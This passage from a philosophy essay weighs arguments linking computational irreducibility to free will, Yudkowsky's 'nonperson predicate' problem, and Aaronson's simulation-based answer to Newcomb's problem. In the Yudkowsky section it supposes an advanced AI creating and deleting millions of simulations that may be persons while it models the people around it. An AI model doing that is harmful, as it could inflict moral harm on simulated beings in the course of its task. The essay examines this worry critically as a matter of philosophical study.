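4. Where a system's long-term behaviour is undecidable, it is also computationally irreducible from some starting states.

The second step fails for simple devices. A thermostat with a timer that stops the boiler from restarting within ten minutes meets all three conditions for autonomy, since it has an internal state, acts on that state, and both senses and changes the temperature. Yet anyone with its manual can predict it. Azadi's proof shows how to set up an autonomous system so that it runs a universal machine, which establishes only that some autonomous systems are universal. The extra condition about arbitrary goals might exclude the thermostat, but it would probably exclude people too, and Azadi's main theorem doesn't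 include it.

The fourth step is also wrong, because undecidability doesn't prevent enormous shortcuts in predicting a system's state at a particular moment. A universal computer could wait one second before its first step, two seconds before its second, four before its third and so on. Whether it will ever stop is undecidable, just as it would be without the delays. But after a million seconds it has completed only 19 steps, so a predictor can skip the waiting and find its state almost immediately.

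Another problem is Azadi's formal definition of irreducibility, which requires the shortest program that turns the input into the output to be about as long as the number of steps the process takes. Rule 30 would not be irreducible under this definition, because its program is only a few lines long. Azadi acknowledges that the framework also often assumes unlimited computing resources, which real systems don't have.

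Even a flawless proof would not answer Bringsjord's objection. A decision that would take a supercomputer a century to predict is just as fixed by the past as one that is easy to predict. Clech (2026), in *Substantive Agency and Computational Non-Anticipability*, accordingly defines free agency to exclude any earlier mechanism that determines the act, "regardless of cost". On this view, computational sourcehood isn't enough for free agency either. If the state of John's brain the previous evening already fixed his choice of an omelette, he didn't choose it freely, even though every simulation would have to include his memories.

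Clech accepts that a compatibilist can define freedom differently, for example as the ability to respond to reasons without coercion. Krumm and Müller rely on the compatibilist premise that a decision can be free if it comes from the agent in the right way. A theorem about Turing machines could show that a decision comes from the agent in that way, but not that this is enough for freedom, so compatibilists and incompatibilists could both accept the theorem and still disagree.

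### When the predictor may contain a person

If predicting John accurately requires a nearly exact copy of his thoughts, the computer in the safe may contain someone who remembers a dead wife and believes he is making breakfast. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky raised a similar problem in *Nonperson Predicates* (December 2008), about an advanced AI that tries to explain the behaviour of the people around it.

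Yudkowsky compares modelling people with modelling the planets. Early models of the planets used circles upon circles and didn't much resemble the solar system. The accurate models that led to the discovery of Neptune simulated simplified planets from moment to moment. The most accurate model of a person might be a simulation detailed enough to be a person. If asked whether it was conscious, it would say yes for much the same reasons as the original. An AI looking for the best model might try out and delete millions of these simulations, which Yudkowsky fears could amount to killing millions of people.

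His proposed safeguard is a test called a nonperson predicate, which returns 1 for every program that is a person and either 1 or 0 for any other program. A 0 therefore guarantees that running the program won't create a person.

Allowing false alarms makes the task easier. No algorithm can correctly sort all programs by what they will eventually do, but a nonperson predicate can return 1 whenever the answer is unclear. A test that always returns 1 is safe but useless. One that returns 0 only for programs that add two numbers and then stop is presumably safe too, but barely more useful. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no nontrivial test to offer.

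In a comment on LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's essay, butnaru gave two reasons why a useful test is hard to find. The test has to approve some complicated programs, including ones that model people acceptably well. It also must not create a person while checking, so it can't just run the program. Krumm and Müller's encrypting machine suggests a third difficulty, since a simulated person might be stored in a program's memory in a form that no inspection could recognise.

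Yudkowsky thinks it likely, though not certain, that a powerful AI trying to model a human as accurately as possible would create a person. His worry depends on there being no sufficiently good shortcut, because if a model that contained no thoughts could predict people just as well, an AI could use that instead. His claim is weaker than computational sourcehood because it concerns only the most accurate models, and he hopes that a test could quickly approve most of the others.

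He also assumes that the right kind of computation can be conscious, whatever it runs on. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue would see no person in the safe, however exact the simulation. Yudkowsky considers the suggestion that a sufficiently abstract model couldn't be conscious, and fairly replies that nobody knows this. Nobody knows that such a model could be conscious either, so the moral risk depends on a question that research on prediction can't answer.

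### Newcomb's problem

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses a similar idea to solve Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about choice that the philosopher Robert Nozick made famous in 1969. There are two boxes, and you can take both or only the second. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1,000,000 if a Predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The Predictor has already filled the boxes, and it has never been wrong in thousands of games.

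There is a strong argument for each choice. Your decision can't change what is already in the boxes, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more. But everyone who took one box left with $1,000,000, and everyone who took both left with $1,000.

In his lecture, Aaronson points out that you could base your choice on anything, such as the number of letters in your first-grade teacher's name. The Predictor can't tell in advance which facts about you will matter, so it seems to need all of them. He calls its task "you-complete", by analogy with NP-complete problems, and suggests that the Predictor would have to run a simulation so accurate that it created another copy of you.

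In that case, while you are deciding, you can't tell whether you are the original or the simulation. If you are the simulation, your choice determines what the Predictor puts in the box. Suppose you think you are the simulation with probability q, and you care only about how much money the original gets. Taking one box instead of two gains $1,000,000 if you are the simulation and costs $1,000 if you aren't. Taking one box is therefore better if q is more than 1/1001, or about 0.1%.

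Aaronson's answer removes the apparent influence of the present on the past, because the simulated choice comes before the Predictor fills the boxes. A student's coin-toss strategy doesn't help the player. If the player takes only one box with probability p and the Predictor fills that box with the same probability, the average winnings are $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p), which is highest when p = 1.

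Another student asked what would happen if you could consult a perfect simulation of yourself and then do the opposite. Aaronson agreed that this would defeat the Predictor, but said that the player doesn't have a copy of the Predictor's computer. This is the same problem as the defiant lamp, and Newcomb's problem avoids it by keeping the prediction secret.

The solution is vulnerable because it assumes that there is no shortcut to predicting the player's choice. Aaronson accepts that Newcomb's problem doesn't need a perfect Predictor. If the Predictor is right with probability a whichever choice people make, those who take one box get $1,000,000a on average, and those who take both get $1,000,000(1 − a) + $1,000. Taking one box is better on average if a is above 50.05%.

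Aaronson once wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys people would press next and was right 70% to 80% of the time. He couldn't beat it himself, even though he knew how it worked. One student held it to exactly 50% and said he had just used his free will. If a similar program could predict people's choices in Newcomb's problem from a questionnaire, the puzzle would remain, but the program would contain no copy of the player. The player could be certain of being the original, so Aaronson's reason for taking one box would no longer apply.

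The solution also assumes that the simulation is conscious, so that a player can't rule out being the simulation. If simulations aren't conscious, a player who was certain of being conscious could conclude that they were the original and take both boxes. But an accurate simulation would reason the same way and make the same choice, so the Predictor would leave the box empty. Players who habitually take one box would still earn more, but not for the reason Aaronson gives.

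Readers of the blog post for Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18* asked what the simulated player would find on opening the box. One suggested that the Predictor could end the simulation once it had its answer. Yudkowsky fears this happening to simulations that are people.

Aaronson also questions whether a perfect copy is physically possible. Under quantum mechanics, nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, although they can move one in a process that destroys the original. A sufficiently good scanner could in principle record everything the Predictor needs if people's choices depend only on things like the strength of their synapses, but not if they also depend on microscopic quantum details. In the 2013 essay, Aaronson explores whether dependence on such details could give people what he calls Knightian freedom, meaning that nobody could assign correct probabilities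 to their choices. Whether the brain works like this is an open empirical question. If it does, the scan of John's apartment would miss information the Predictor needs, and a faster computer in the safe couldn't make up for it.
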